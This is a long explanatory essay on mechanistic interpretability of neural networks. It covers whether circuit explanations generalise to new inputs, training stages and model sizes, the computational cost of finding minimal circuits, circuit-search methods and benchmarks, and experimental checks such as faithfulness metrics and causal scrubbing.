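Friedman and colleagues trained small transformers to close brackets correctly in strings with 20 types of bracket, nested up to 10 deep. They then simplified the second layer by reducing the attention head's queries and keys, the activations it compares to judge relevance, to four dimensions. The simplified network gave nearly the same answers as the original on familiar bracket patterns, but often disagreed with it on new patterns, where the original was still almost perfect. The simplified activations kept coarse information, such as whether a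 bracket was at an odd or even depth, but lost finer distinctions that the network needed for unfamiliar strings.

Another simplification made the head use only its highest-scoring position. The simplified network matched the original except on strings nested more deeply than those in training, where it did slightly better. An explanation based on this simplification would have predicted too few mistakes on those strings.

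Friedman and colleagues found a similar gap in larger networks trained on Java code and tested on other programming languages. The gap was wide for words repeated from earlier in the code. After they simplified one attention head, the network kept 75% of its correct predictions of these words in Java, but as few as 61% in an unfamiliar language. The head appeared to be an induction head, which finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and predicts the token that followed it. They found no such gap on more deeply nested Java code, so unfamiliar inputs don't always expose a bad simplification.

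A later experiment suggests why the details are lost. *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* (2024) describes a small network that had learned an easy feature and a hard one. The network still identified the easy feature perfectly when only the two directions of greatest variance were kept, but it did no better than chance on the hard one, which needed at least four. A network can depend on a feature it represents weakly, so low variance is a poor reason to leave something out of an explanation.

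Friedman and colleagues point out a similar problem in neuroscience. Early research on the retina used images of simple bars and grids, which could not have revealed that some retinal neurons respond only when an object moves differently from its background.

### The name circuit on harder sentences

If we insert "Mary was happy" before John gives the drink, both names occur twice. The three-step account of the name circuit then predicts that GPT-2 small has no name left to output, because the circuit discards repeated names. But Nainani, Vaidyanathan and colleagues (2024), in *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability*, found that the model still prefers the right name about 89% of the time, so the account is wrong or incomplete for these sentences.

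They also ran the circuit by itself, replacing all activity outside it with average values, and then searched for circuits that worked better on the new sentences. The table shows the average preference for the right name over the wrong one, in log odds.

| Times the right name appears | Whole network | Original circuit | New circuit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Once | 3.48 | 3.12 | not needed |
| Twice | 2.12 | 2.72 | 1.62 |
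| Three times | 1.23 | 3.17 | 0.97 |

On the harder sentences, the original circuit did better than the whole network. This counts against it as an explanation, because an explanation of a network should also account for what the network does badly. The circuit scored well because the test had cut the routes by which a repeated "Mary" could reach the heads that detect repetition, so those heads responded only to the repeated "John".

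The new circuits contain all 26 of the original heads and all 110 of the original connections. They add 10 connections when the right name appears twice and 20 when it appears three times. So the components generalised well, but the stated procedure did not. Nainani and colleagues only partly explain how the network chooses between two repeated names. One head favours whichever name came first, and the network performs better when that name is the correct answer.

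Circuits for this task also vary from sentence to sentence. *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (2026) traced a separate circuit for each sentence and found that the circuits clustered by sentence format. A single circuit averaged over many formats may not describe any of them exactly.

### When the network itself works differently

An explanation can fail on new inputs because the network really does use a different method there. Sun (2025), in *Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization*, proposed a way to measure this. First, divide a task into subtasks. Then, for each connection e in a network, calculate

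c(e) = average of [ score without e − score with e ]

over the inputs of one subtask, where the score is any chosen measure of performance. These values show how much each connection matters for that subtask. The rank correlation between two subtasks is 1 if they put the connections in the same order of importance. Sun calls a network circuit-stable if the average correlation between subtasks is above a chosen threshold, for every way of dividing the task under consideration.

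Sun tested Gemma-2-2B, a Google network with 2 billion parameters, on 64 addition subtasks, one for each combination of lengths from one to eight digits. With a threshold of 0.6, the subtasks fell into roughly five families. Sums with the longer number first were in a different family from sums with the longer number second. Reversing the order changed Gemma's accuracy by more than 20 percentage points in some cases, even though the correct answer stays the same. An explanation of how Gemma adds when the longer number comes first may therefore not cover the reverse order.

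The number of families depends on the threshold. At 0.4 there is only one, and as the threshold approaches 1 every subtask becomes its own family. So whether Gemma has one method of addition or several depends partly on how similar two methods must be to count as the same.

Whether a network should keep using the same mechanism depends on how the input changes. If a logical expression contains both "not" and "and", adding brackets can change the answer, so a network should treat the two versions differently. Brackets never change the answer when "not" is the only operator, yet phi-1.5, a small language model, relied on different connections when Sun added them to such expressions, and its performance fell by 40%.

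Sun also relates stability to description length. A network with several mechanisms for one job takes longer to describe than a network with one, so its description length gives a weaker guarantee of how it will perform on new inputs. But Sun's evidence covers only a few tasks. The method compares which connections matter, not what they compute, so two subtasks with low correlation might still use the same algorithm.

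### More training, larger networks and other runs

Companies often continue to train a network after researchers have studied it. In *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024) tested whether explanations still hold after further training. They looked for circuits in Pythia, a family of networks with published versions from many stages of training. They examined networks with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters over 300 billion tokens of training, using four simple tasks, including the choice between John and Mary.

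Individual heads changed roles during training. In the network with 160 million parameters, one head began copying names to the output after about 4 billion tokens and stopped at about 30 billion, and other heads took over. To test whether the overall procedure stayed the same, Tigges and colleagues measured how much of each step's effect came from the expected types of head. Once the circuit had formed, these shares were fairly steady, at over 70% for the heads that choose the name and generally over 50% for the other steps. The shares were also high in larger networks, though the 160-million-parameter network's circuit lacked a type of duplicate-detecting head that the other networks' circuits had.

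A share of 50% leaves plenty of room for other mechanisms. Tigges and colleagues also stress that they studied simple tasks in one family of networks, and that harder tasks may allow more varied algorithms. Even a simple task may allow several. Friedman and colleagues note that other small networks trained on modular addition used qualitatively different algorithms from the one Nanda and colleagues described.

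It is unclear what it means for two networks to share a mechanism, because heads within a layer are numbered arbitrarily. Trott (2025), in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, proposes five ways components might correspond. They might do the same job, develop at the same stage of training, occupy similar positions, interact with similar components, or have similar arrangements of weights.

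Trott compared nine training runs of Pythia at each of four sizes, looking for heads that bring in information from the previous token. These heads emerged at about the same point in every size, after roughly 2 billion tokens, but their positions in the network varied much more. A claim about when such a head appears therefore generalises better than a claim about where it is. Trott measured only which tokens the heads drew on, which doesn't fully establish what they do.

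In *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, Sun and Toneva (2026) try to determine whether two networks share an explanation before anyone has stated it. They treat two explanations as equivalent if all their possible implementations are equivalent, and estimate this by comparing the networks' internal activity. If the method proves reliable, researchers could learn which networks an explanation is likely to cover before finding the explanation itself.

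There is less evidence about whether explanations carry over to other tasks. Tigges and colleagues found that induction heads contribute both to choosing a name and to completing a span of years with a later date, so knowing what these heads do helps explain both behaviours. But the full explanation of one task does not transfer to the other, because the year task also relies on heads that favour the next item in a sequence.

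### Do the same features come back?

Training a second sparse autoencoder on the same network can produce a different dictionary of features. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 autoencoders on one layer of GPT-2. All of them received the same data in the same order, and only their random starting weights differed. A feature counted as reappearing in another run if that run contained a feature pointing in a similar direction, with a cosine of at least 0.7. For each feature they calculated

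p = (number of other runs in which it reappears) / 95

About 52% of the 16,384 features reappeared in at least 95% of the other runs. Another 10% were unstable, reappearing in at most 5% of them, and training for ten times as long reduced their share only to about 8%. Removing some of the stable features harmed the network's predictions much more than removing four times as many unstable ones.

Gerasimov and colleagues repeated the procedure on an untrained GPT-2 with random weights. The share of stable features fell sharply, but automatically generated descriptions of the features could still score well. As with the random directions in BERT, it was easy to find a plausible description where the network had learned nothing. Training several autoencoders can expose this failure when the descriptions alone do not.

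The unstable features differed between runs, but together they covered nearly the same subspace (the set of directions that can be made by mixing them), so they were not just noise. Gerasimov and colleagues produced the same effect with artificial data in which 20 of the 100 true features lay in a single plane. The autoencoders reliably recovered the other 80 features and the plane itself, but the features they found within the plane reappeared only about a quarter of the time.

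In GPT-2 the shared subspace is large. The unstable features effectively span about 60% of the layer's 768 dimensions, so even unrelated subspaces of that size would overlap considerably. A classifier trained to pick out the unstable features in one run worked almost as well on other runs, which is more convincing than the overlap.

Reproducibility also doesn't guarantee accuracy. An older autoencoder design produced almost no unstable features, but it captured 83% of the variance in the activations, compared with 89% for the main design. All 96 autoencoders also rest on the same assumptions about what features are like, so they could all make the same mistake.

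### Which level of description carries over?

In *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) conclude from results like these that an explanation may hold at a higher level of description even when it fails at a lower one. In Pythia the algorithm persisted although the heads changed, and in the autoencoders the subspace persisted although the features changed. Similarly, very different connection strengths can produce the same stomach rhythm in crabs and lobsters. Hu and colleagues advise researchers to test what stays the same across conditions and, if necessary, to move the explanation to that level.

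The name circuit is an exception to this pattern. When the sentences changed, the heads and connections carried over, but the three-step procedure, the most abstract part of the explanation, failed. Which level of an explanation still holds seems to depend on what changes. Further training can move a function from one head to another, which can make claims about particular heads false. New sentences don't change the network's weights, but they can reveal steps that a summary of the procedure left out.

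Moving to a higher level also has a drawback, because abstract claims often hold in more cases by ruling out less. In the permutation networks, the older observations about matrices and cosets held in more cases than the vector account but explained less.

The right level of explanation also depends on the purpose. An engineer who wants to disable a behaviour in one network has to know which heads to remove, and check again after further training. Someone who wants to predict how a future network will perform the same task needs claims that still hold after retraining, even if those claims don't identify any particular heads.

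## Can a good explanation be found at a feasible cost?

Even an explanation that holds in every new case is useful only to people who can find it, and finding it takes data, computing time and labour. Many neuroscientists think they mainly lack data, and that with enough recordings they could work out how the brain processes information. Konrad Kording, who later joined Timothy Lillicrap in doubting that brains have a compact description, helped to test this idea on a machine that engineers understand completely.

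### Neuroscience on a microchip

In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) studied the MOS 6502, the processor in the Apple I. Others had already photographed the chip under a microscope and worked out how its 3,510 transistors connect, which made an exact simulation possible. Jonas and Kording used the simulation to start up three games, Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall, and treated each game as a behaviour. They could record every transistor and destroy any of them, which no neuroscientist can do with all the neurons of a human brain.

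They also knew how the processor works. It reads an instruction from memory, decodes it and switches on the parts that carry it out. These include registers, which hold numbers, and an arithmetic unit, which adds and subtracts them. The arithmetic unit contains adders built from logic gates, which are made of transistors. A successful analysis would have recovered at least some of this hierarchy.

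Removing any one of 1,565 transistors made no difference, while removing any one of 1,560 others stopped all three games from starting. For a few hundred more, removal stopped only one or two of the games. Each transistor helps carry out some simple function, such as adding, that any program might use. None is specialised for a game, though a careless researcher might have concluded from these results that one was specialised for Donkey Kong.

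Their other analyses also found patterns, many of them similar to patterns in recordings from brains.

| What they analysed | What they found | What they knew about the chip |
|---|---|---|
| The wiring | Several types of transistor | All the transistors are physically of one type |
| Each transistor's activity and the brightness of the latest pixel | A few transistors strongly tuned to brightness | The five they examined have no direct role in setting it |
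| Average activity in each region | Rhythms that differ between regions | The rhythms are by-products of the computation |
| Whether one region's past activity helps to predict another's | Several influences between regions, and none from the accumulator (which holds results) to the registers in Pitfall | Some of the influences are real, but the accumulator does affect the registers |
| The main patterns across all transistors | Patterns that follow the clock and the signal for reading or writing memory | Both signals are real, but they reveal little about how the chip processes information |

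Jonas and Kording used neuroscience's data analysis methods to study a simulated microprocessor. The simulation produced about 1.5 gigabytes of data per second, but none of the methods recovered the hierarchy of information processing in the chip. The two concluded that neuroscientists could have unlimited data and still not understand the brain using these methods.

*A Minimal Intervention Definition of Reverse Engineering a Neural Circuit* (2021) responds to the chip study by defining success. On its definition, someone who has reverse-engineered a system should be able to compress its description into a few bits. This rules out storing a simulation of the whole chip, even though one could argue that the simulation is a perfect account of it. The simulation is like the full trace of a neural network, which is easy to get but explains very little.

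Other critics questioned the comparison with brains. Michael Lewicki, an expert on neural processing, told Communications of the ACM that one group's failure on a chip does not show that a whole field will fail on the brain after decades of developing specialised tools. He agreed that more data would not be enough, and said this was why theorists were needed. The blogger vigji, in *Can a Neuroscientist Understand an LLM?*, calls the analogy "a bit strawman-y", because similar methods have taught neuroscientists something about real brains. Neuroscientists have found neurons that respond to a particular person, such as Jennifer Aniston, and have erased specific memories in animals. vigji argues that engineers deliberately hide the workings of each level of a computer from the levels above and below, so a transistor reveals almost nothing about a game, whereas a neuron may reveal more about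 a behaviour.

Some of these examples are stronger than others. A neuron that responds to Jennifer Aniston could be as misleading as a transistor tuned to brightness, since neither response establishes what the component does. Erasing a memory is better evidence because it is an intervention with a specific predicted result.

Jonas and Kording acknowledged that their experiment was unfavourable to the methods in some ways. They recorded the chip only while the games started up, which uses a narrow range of its functions. Removing transistors might also have been more informative if the chip had been repeating a single operation, such as addition. But neuroscientists have the same problem, because they can rarely get an animal to use only one function of its brain.

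### Removing several parts at once

Removing parts one at a time can mislead even in a tiny system. Suppose either of two parts can do a job worth 10 points. If an experimenter removes one, the other takes over and the score stays at 10, so each part looks useless. The experimenter has to remove both to see that they matter.

The Shapley value, which comes from game theory, takes account of such combinations. Let v(S) be the score when only the parts in the set S are working. The value of part *i* is

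φᵢ = average of [ v(S with i) − v(S) ]

where the average runs over every order in which one could add the parts, and S contains those added before *i*. In the example, whichever part comes first adds 10 points and the second adds nothing, so each has a value of 5. The values always add up to the score of the intact system, less whatever it would score with no parts working.

Fakhar and Hilgetag (2022), in *Systematic perturbation of an artificial neural network*, compared the two approaches on a small network evolved to play Space Invaders. Silencing one unit, neuron 0, had almost no effect on the score, but cutting only its connection to itself did more damage than cutting any other connection. Anyone who silenced only whole units would have dismissed neuron 0, though it was the most important unit according to the Shapley values.

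The network played poorly, averaging 337 points compared with 148 for random moves and about 1,650 for a person, so better networks may behave differently. The result still shows that removing every part one at a time can miss a vital part. But testing combinations takes a lot of computation because N parts have 2^N combinations, and Fakhar and Hilgetag had to estimate the values from 1,000 random orders.

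### How hard is it to find the smallest circuit?

The search for a circuit has the same problem. Each component is either in the circuit or out of it, so a network with n components has 2ⁿ possible circuits. Thirty components give more than a billion. GPT-2 small's 144 attention heads alone give about 2 × 10⁴³. At a billion circuits per second, checking them all would take far longer than the age of the universe.

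A clever method might not need to check them all. In *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2024) asked when such methods exist. They used complexity theory, which studies how the work needed to solve a problem grows with the problem's size. Computer scientists usually call a problem tractable if the work grows no faster than a fixed power of the size, such as n² or n³. Nobody has found a method that fast for the problems known as NP-hard, and most computer scientists believe none exists.

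Adolfi and colleagues began by defining precisely what a researcher might look for. A circuit query specifies a network, usually one or more inputs, and a property the circuit must have. One query is to find the smallest circuit that gives the same answer as the whole network on one input. A stricter query is to find the smallest circuit that does so on every possible input. Another is to find the smallest set of components whose removal changes the network's answer.

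They proved that many such queries are intractable for multilayer perceptrons, which are simple networks made of layers of units without attention heads. Many remain intractable even when some features of the network or the circuit are small. Approximation often doesn't help either, because no fast method can guarantee a circuit close to the smallest one, for several definitions of "close". These results depend on standard assumptions such as P ≠ NP.

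Some less ambitious queries are tractable. One is to find a unit whose activation is above some threshold on one set of inputs and below it on another, which only requires running the network on those inputs and checking each unit. Another is to find a quasi-minimal circuit, which performs the task and contains at least one component it can't perform the task without.

Finding a quasi-minimal circuit is quick. If the components are removed one by one, in any order, some removal must break the circuit, because the whole network does the job and an empty circuit doesn't. Checking the halfway point shows which half to search next, and repeating this finds a component whose removal breaks the circuit, among a million, in about 20 checks. But the guarantee is weak, since all the other components may be unnecessary.

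Researchers more often prune a network by testing each component and removing it if the circuit still works. An example from Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, shows how this can go wrong. A network has two binary inputs, A and B, and six components that output

B, A, A, A XOR B, A XOR B, 0

The network combines all six outputs by XOR. Equal values cancel in pairs, so the result is B. Pruning removes the sixth component, which does nothing, and then stops because removing any one of the other five changes the result. This leaves a circuit of five components, although the first alone would give the right answer. Shrinking the circuit further requires trying to remove two components together, such as the two that output A. In other networks, removing pairs may not be enough, and the search is hard because there are so many larger combinations to try.

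The reported size of a circuit is therefore usually an upper limit on the size needed, like the length of the shortest program anyone has found for a string. Someone may later find a smaller circuit that works just as well.

### The cost of showing that something is unnecessary

A compact explanation leaves things out, and showing that this is safe can take a lot of work. Simas (2026), in *Less Is Harder Than More*, studied this problem for a system's inputs, not its internal components. Suppose a delivery form records an address and whether the customer must sign. Without the signature field, two orders can look identical even though one requires a signature and the other allows the driver to leave the parcel. One such pair is enough to prove that the field is necessary, but proving that a field is unnecessary requires showing that no such pair exists.

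Checking whether a single input can be removed is coNP-complete if a compact circuit computes the system's scores and all combinations of inputs are allowed. In coNP problems, a "no" answer has a short proof, which here is a pair of conflicting cases. A "yes" answer may have no short proof, and nobody knows a fast method that works for every such system.

Simas also examined a handwritten-digit classifier whose input was an image divided into 16 blocks, each with four possible values. Eleven blocks were enough to reproduce all its decisions on the 510 distinct images held back from training, but reproducing its decisions on all 4¹⁶ (about 4.3 billion) possible images required 15. An explanation that mentioned only those 11 blocks would have been right about every held-out image but wrong about some others.

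The classifier was a decision tree, a flowchart of simple tests on the blocks, and each endpoint covers a range of images. Comparing endpoints with different decisions was therefore enough to determine which blocks mattered, without running all 4.3 billion images. The tree's structure made the problem easy for this classifier, though it remains hard in general.

Trained networks may also have structure that makes the search easier, as Adolfi and colleagues acknowledge. Hardness results concern the worst possible networks, which training may rarely produce. Planning the shortest route through many cities is also NP-hard, yet computers have found provably shortest routes through tens of thousands of them. The search for circuits might be similarly easy in practice, but nobody can yet prove that a circuit found in a large network is optimal. Unless the standard assumptions are false, the theorems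 still rule out a method that is both fast and guaranteed to work on every network.

### How researchers search in practice

The most direct way to find a circuit is to test connections one at a time. Researchers run the network on one input, replace the value carried by one connection with its value from another input, and measure how much the output changes. If it hardly changes, they remove the connection. Testing 10,000 connections on 100 pairs of inputs takes a million runs.

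Edge attribution patching replaces most of those runs with calculus. For each pair of inputs, it runs the network forwards twice, once on each input. A single backward pass then gives the slope of the output with respect to every activation at once. The estimated effect of replacing an activation a with a different value a′ is

(a′ − a) × slope

The example above now needs about 300 passes, but the estimates can be wrong. Suppose a unit's inputs add up to −1, and the replacement would raise the total to 2. Because the unit outputs zero when the total is negative, its output would rise from 0 to 2. At −1 the slope is zero, so the estimated effect is also zero. A refinement uses the average slope between −1 and 2. The slope is 1 over two-thirds of that range, so the estimate becomes 3 × 2/3 = 2, which is correct.

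Bhaskar, Wettig and colleagues, in *Finding Transformer Circuits with Edge Pruning*, criticise earlier methods for relying on either inefficient searches or inaccurate approximations. They instead give each connection an adjustable gate and use gradient descent to learn which gates to close. This has worked on a language model with 13 billion parameters, but it needs a gate for every possible connection, and there are 625 million possible connections between two dictionaries of 25,000 features each.

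Yin, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models*, avoid interventions during the search. Their method, CircuitLasso, records the activations and tries to predict each component's activity xⱼ from the activity of earlier components. It chooses the weights A that minimise

Σⱼ (xⱼ − Σᵢ Aᵢⱼ xᵢ)² + λ Σ |Aᵢⱼ|

where the first term is added up over all the recorded inputs. The second term penalises every nonzero weight, so weak connections drop out. A larger λ gives a smaller circuit.

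CircuitLasso takes little compute because it needs only recordings, but like the analysis of regional activity in the microprocessor, it can link two components that are active together even if neither affects the other. Yin and colleagues found a connection in GPT-2 small between a feature for hunger and thirst and a feature for words ending in "-self". They consider it spurious and suspect that the two kinds of word often occurred in the same sentences. Unlike Jonas and Kording, they know the order in which a transformer's layers operate, so they never mistake a later component for a cause of an earlier one. They also warn against reading the weights as exact causal effects. Their method seems best suited to narrowing down the candidates, which researchers can then test by intervention.

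### Scoring the search on known mechanisms

Jonas and Kording urged neuroscientists to test their methods on systems whose workings are known, and interpretability researchers now do this with networks built for the purpose. Tracr, a compiler that Google DeepMind researchers released in 2023, turns a short program into the weights of a transformer, so researchers know the mechanism from the start. InterpBench is a collection of 86 transformers trained to contain known circuits.

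Yin and colleagues compared the gradient methods with CircuitLasso on 16 of the main InterpBench tasks and on the task of choosing between two names. They counted an error for every connection that a method missed or wrongly included.

| Method | Average errors per circuit | Average time in seconds |
|---|---|---|
| Edge attribution patching | 3.61 | 33.7 |
| The same with averaged slopes | 2.98 | 49.1 |
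| CircuitLasso | 3.16 | 16.3 |
| CircuitLasso with nonlinear predictions | 2.84 | about 60 |

The differences in accuracy are small. On 11 of the 16 constructed tasks, CircuitLasso had the same average error as edge attribution patching with averaged slopes, and Yin and colleagues do not claim that any difference is statistically significant. About 81% of CircuitLasso's errors were missed connections, so its circuits are more likely to leave out a connection than to include a wrong one.

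These scores may not carry over to ordinary language models, because people can only plant circuits they can already describe. The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (MIB), which Aaron Mueller and colleagues introduced in 2025, mostly uses ordinary trained models. Nobody knows their true circuits, so MIB mainly scores a circuit by its faithfulness, which here means how well it reproduces the model's behaviour. Gradient estimates and learned gates did best at finding circuits. In a separate test of locating particular variables, features from sparse autoencoders did no better than the model's raw units.

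### The labour of interpretation

A list of connections becomes an explanation only once someone has worked out what the components do, and this can take much longer than the search. On a model with 9 billion parameters, Yin and colleagues needed 107 seconds to pick out the features that mattered for predicting a person's profession from a biography, compared with 908 seconds for a method based on interventions. Neither figure includes the time people spent reading the features to decide which were about gender so that they could remove them.

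Anthropic researchers traced how the company's language model Claude 3.5 Haiku answered individual prompts, drawing a graph of the features involved and how they affected one another. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025) reports that the graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. According to Anthropic, a person needed a few hours to understand the circuits for a prompt of only tens of words. If each attempt took three hours, successful or not, finding a satisfying explanation for just one prompt would take about 12 hours.

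AI systems could do some of this reading. In 2023, researchers at OpenAI had GPT-4 write a description of each of the 307,200 units in the hidden layers of GPT-2 XL, and tested how well the descriptions predicted the units' activations. Just over 1,000 of the descriptions scored at least 0.8, where 1 is perfect. Language models have improved a great deal since, so this result is a poor guide to what they can do now. But a model that wrote better descriptions would not remove the difficulty of telling which ones are right. Automatically generated descriptions also scored well on features from the untrained GPT-2, which had learned nothing. If descriptions become easy to produce, most of the work will be in checking them.

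### Is ease of discovery a merit of the explanation?

The effort needed to find an explanation depends on who is looking and what tools they have. If Nanda and colleagues had needed ten years to find the circles in the addition network, their account would have been just as accurate and short. Similarly, when CircuitLasso finds a circuit in a third of the time another method takes, the speed does not make the circuit better.

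Ease of discovery may also depend on the system under study. In *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity*, Barceló, Monet and colleagues (2020) propose that one kind of model is more interpretable than another if questions about it take less computation to answer. They compare multilayer perceptrons with two simpler kinds of model: decision diagrams, which generalise decision trees, and perceptrons, which have no hidden layers.

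| Question | Decision diagrams | Perceptrons | Multilayer perceptrons |
|---|---|---|---|
| How few changes to the input would alter the answer? | Tractable | Tractable | Intractable |
| What is the smallest part of the input that guarantees the answer? | Intractable | Tractable | Intractable |
| How many ways of filling in missing inputs give a "yes"? | Tractable | Intractable | Intractable |

Multilayer perceptrons are the hardest or joint hardest for every question, which fits the common view that they are difficult to interpret. But neither of the simpler models is easier than the other for all three questions, so ease depends on the question as well as the model. Barceló and colleagues do not claim that their definition of interpretability is the right one. Their measure ranks models and gives no reason to prefer one explanation of a model to another.

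Methods differ in what they can find, so an explanation's ease of discovery is not a good sign that it is true. Gao and colleagues chose circuits that looked simple and still spent about a day on each of the three. The microprocessor's clock signal was easy to find because it affects so many transistors, but it reveals little about how the chip adds. Researchers who judged networks only by the mechanisms they had found would probably conclude that networks are simpler than they are.

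The time needed to find an explanation is still a good reason to look for one explanation before another, and here generality does matter. At 12 hours per prompt, explaining 1,000 prompts separately would take 12,000 hours. A single explanation that took 1,000 hours to find would save 11,000 hours, provided it held for all 1,000 prompts.

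## How can an explanation be checked by experiment?

Convincing descriptions are easy to generate even for a network that has learned nothing, so an explanation needs a test it could fail. In most of these tests, researchers intervene on parts of the network and compare the result with what the explanation predicts. The standard test case has been the name circuit in GPT-2 small, which completes "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary".

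### Faithfulness, completeness and minimality

Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, sorted the circuit's 26 attention heads into seven classes.

| Class | Heads | What the heads do |
|---|---|---|
| Previous token | 2 | Copy information about each word to the next position |
| Duplicate token | 3 | Signal that "John" has occurred before, and where |
| Induction | 4 | Give the same signal by another route |
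| Subject inhibition | 4 | Steer the name movers away from "John" |
| Name mover | 3 | Copy the name they attend to, "Mary", to the output |
| Negative name mover | 2 | Lower the score of the name they attend to |
| Backup name mover | 8 | Copy the name if the name movers stop working |

To run the circuit on its own, they replaced the output of every head outside it with that head's average output over sentences that mention three different people. This average keeps the grammar but loses the information about which name occurs twice. Setting the output to zero would be arbitrary, because later parts of the model may depend on its usual level. They left the layers between the attention layers running, so the test does not cover what those layers contribute.

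Let F(C) be the average log odds of the right name over the wrong one when only the circuit C is working, and F(M) the same for the whole model. A circuit is faithful if

|F(M) − F(C)|

is small. The whole model scored 3.56, which makes "Mary" about 35 times as probable as "John". The circuit fell short by 0.46, so it recovered 87% of the score and made "Mary" about 22 times as probable.

A faithful circuit can still leave out half the mechanism. Suppose a network contains two identical circuits, C₁ and C₂, and gives the right answer if either works. C₁ alone would get a perfect score. Wang and colleagues therefore also required completeness, meaning that for every set K of the circuit's components,

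|F(C without K) − F(M without K)|

is small. In the example, C₁ fails when K is all of C₁, because that leaves the circuit with nothing while the network still has C₂. GPT-2 small has redundancy of this kind. Silencing all three name movers reduced the log odds by only 5%, because the backup heads took over.

Twenty-six heads have 67 million subsets, too many to test them all. The gaps were small for random subsets and for whole classes of heads. But when Wang and colleagues searched for the worst subsets, they found gaps of up to 3.09, or 87% of the whole model's score. The circuit is therefore incomplete, and they could not interpret most of the subsets that showed this.

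The last criterion, minimality, excludes useless parts. For each component v of the circuit, there must be some set K of other components for which

|F(C without K) − F(C without K and v)|

is large. K is necessary because of redundancy: if a circuit includes both C₁ and C₂, removing a part of C₁ has no effect until C₂ is gone. All 26 heads passed, but the smallest effects were only about 1% of the whole model's score.

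A circuit with half as many heads, and no backup or negative heads, came within 0.1 of the whole model's score, so it scored better on faithfulness than the full circuit. Tests on random subsets were enough to show that it was incomplete, although the search for the worst subsets found similarly large gaps in both circuits.

### How the method of silencing changes the score

The figure of 87% also depends on how researchers silence the rest of the network. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, surveyed seven earlier studies and found that no two had used the same procedure. They then varied the procedure for the name circuit. Silencing connections instead of whole heads raised the score substantially. Replacing the silenced activity with activity from another sentence instead of an average lowered it, as did silencing every position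 in the sentence instead of only those outside the circuit. The combination closest to what Wang and colleagues had claimed gave a median score well over 100%, meaning the circuit's output favoured the right name more strongly than the whole model's did.

The percentage a circuit recovers even depends on whether averaging comes before or after dividing the circuit's score by the whole model's. Suppose the model scores 4 on one sentence and 1 on another, while the circuit scores 3 and 2. Both average 2.5, so averaging first gives a recovery of 100%. Dividing first gives 75% for the first sentence and 200% for the second, which average 137.5%. Wang and colleagues averaged first, which gives the lower figure for the name circuit too. Miller and colleagues also found that the circuit matched the model on average but not on many individual sentences.

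Some of these choices have a right answer. If an explanation names specific connections, the test should silence connections. In other cases, the choice of method helps define the question. Miller and colleagues illustrate this with a small transformer compiled to report what proportion of the characters so far are x's. One of its connections carries only positional information, which is the same for every input. Zeroing that connection breaks the computation, but replacing its activity with its activity on another input does not. The connection belongs to the circuit only if working out positions counts as part of the task. Earlier researchers had concluded that three automatic search methods failed on this network, but they had compared circuits found by replacement with an answer key based on zeroing. All three methods scored perfectly against a key based on replacement.

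Researchers have since standardised parts of the procedure. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, their benchmark for circuit searches, fixed which altered input supplies the replacement activity for each test sentence. They also rescaled faithfulness to

f(C) = [F(C) − F(∅)] / [F(M) − F(∅)]

where F(∅) is the score with everything silenced. If the whole model scores 4, the circuit 3 and the silenced model −1, the circuit's faithfulness is 4/5, or 80%. They calculate f for circuits of ten sizes, from 0.1% of the connections to all of them, and combine the results in two ways. The first (CPR) is the average of f, which rewards finding parts that help with the task. The second (CMD) is the average distance of f from 1, which rewards matching the model, including what it does badly.

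The competition described in *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) used both measures, and *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) reports the second. *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* (2025) objects to the second measure, arguing that a method that correctly finds parts that hinder the task, such as the negative name movers, will score worse for including them in its circuits.

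Scores that share a common standard can be compared, but they still depend on how connections are silenced. *Circuit Condensation* (2026) silences them using activity from an altered prompt. When average activity was used instead, two of the paper's circuits for completing Python documentation scored zero, while another still scored 0.92. The paper therefore compares circuits only under a single method and doesn't claim that a circuit would work with everything else set to zero.

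### Causal scrubbing

Faithfulness tests whether the right parts are in the circuit, but not whether the explanation correctly describes what those parts do. In 2022 the AI safety organisation Redwood Research proposed a stricter test, *Causal Scrubbing*, which treats an explanation as a claim about which activations one can swap between inputs without affecting the model's behaviour. If, according to the explanation, a part computes only whether a string contains an x, then replacing its activations on one string with an x with those from any other string with an x should not affect the behaviour.

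One of their examples was a small network that judges whether a string of brackets is balanced. A simplified explanation of it has two parts. Part A checks that there are as many closing brackets as opening ones, part B checks that no bracket closes before it opens, and the network answers "balanced" if both checks succeed. The test then goes as follows:

1. Choose an input, such as (()), which passes both checks.
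2. Replace A's activity with its activity on a random string that gives the same result on A's check, such as ))((, which has two brackets of each kind.
3. Replace B's activity with its activity on a random string that gives the same result on B's check, such as ((((.
4. Replace everything the explanation calls irrelevant with activity from unrelated strings.
5. See whether the network still answers "balanced", and repeat for many inputs.

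Neither replacement string is balanced, so the network should get the right answer only if A and B pass on the results of their checks and nothing else that affects the answer. If A also counted how deeply the brackets were nested, and a later part used that count, the replacements would disrupt the answer. The usual score compares the network's error after the replacements with its ordinary error and with its error when all its activity comes from random inputs.

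In a deeper explanation, the test must also replace the inputs to each part in the same way, and so on back to the beginning. It therefore has to treat every path through the network separately, and the number of paths grows exponentially with the number of layers. Miller and colleagues left the method out of their experiments because it often takes too much computation. Gao and colleagues tested their sparse circuits by substituting average activity, and report that even one of causal scrubbing's two conditions was much harder to satisfy.

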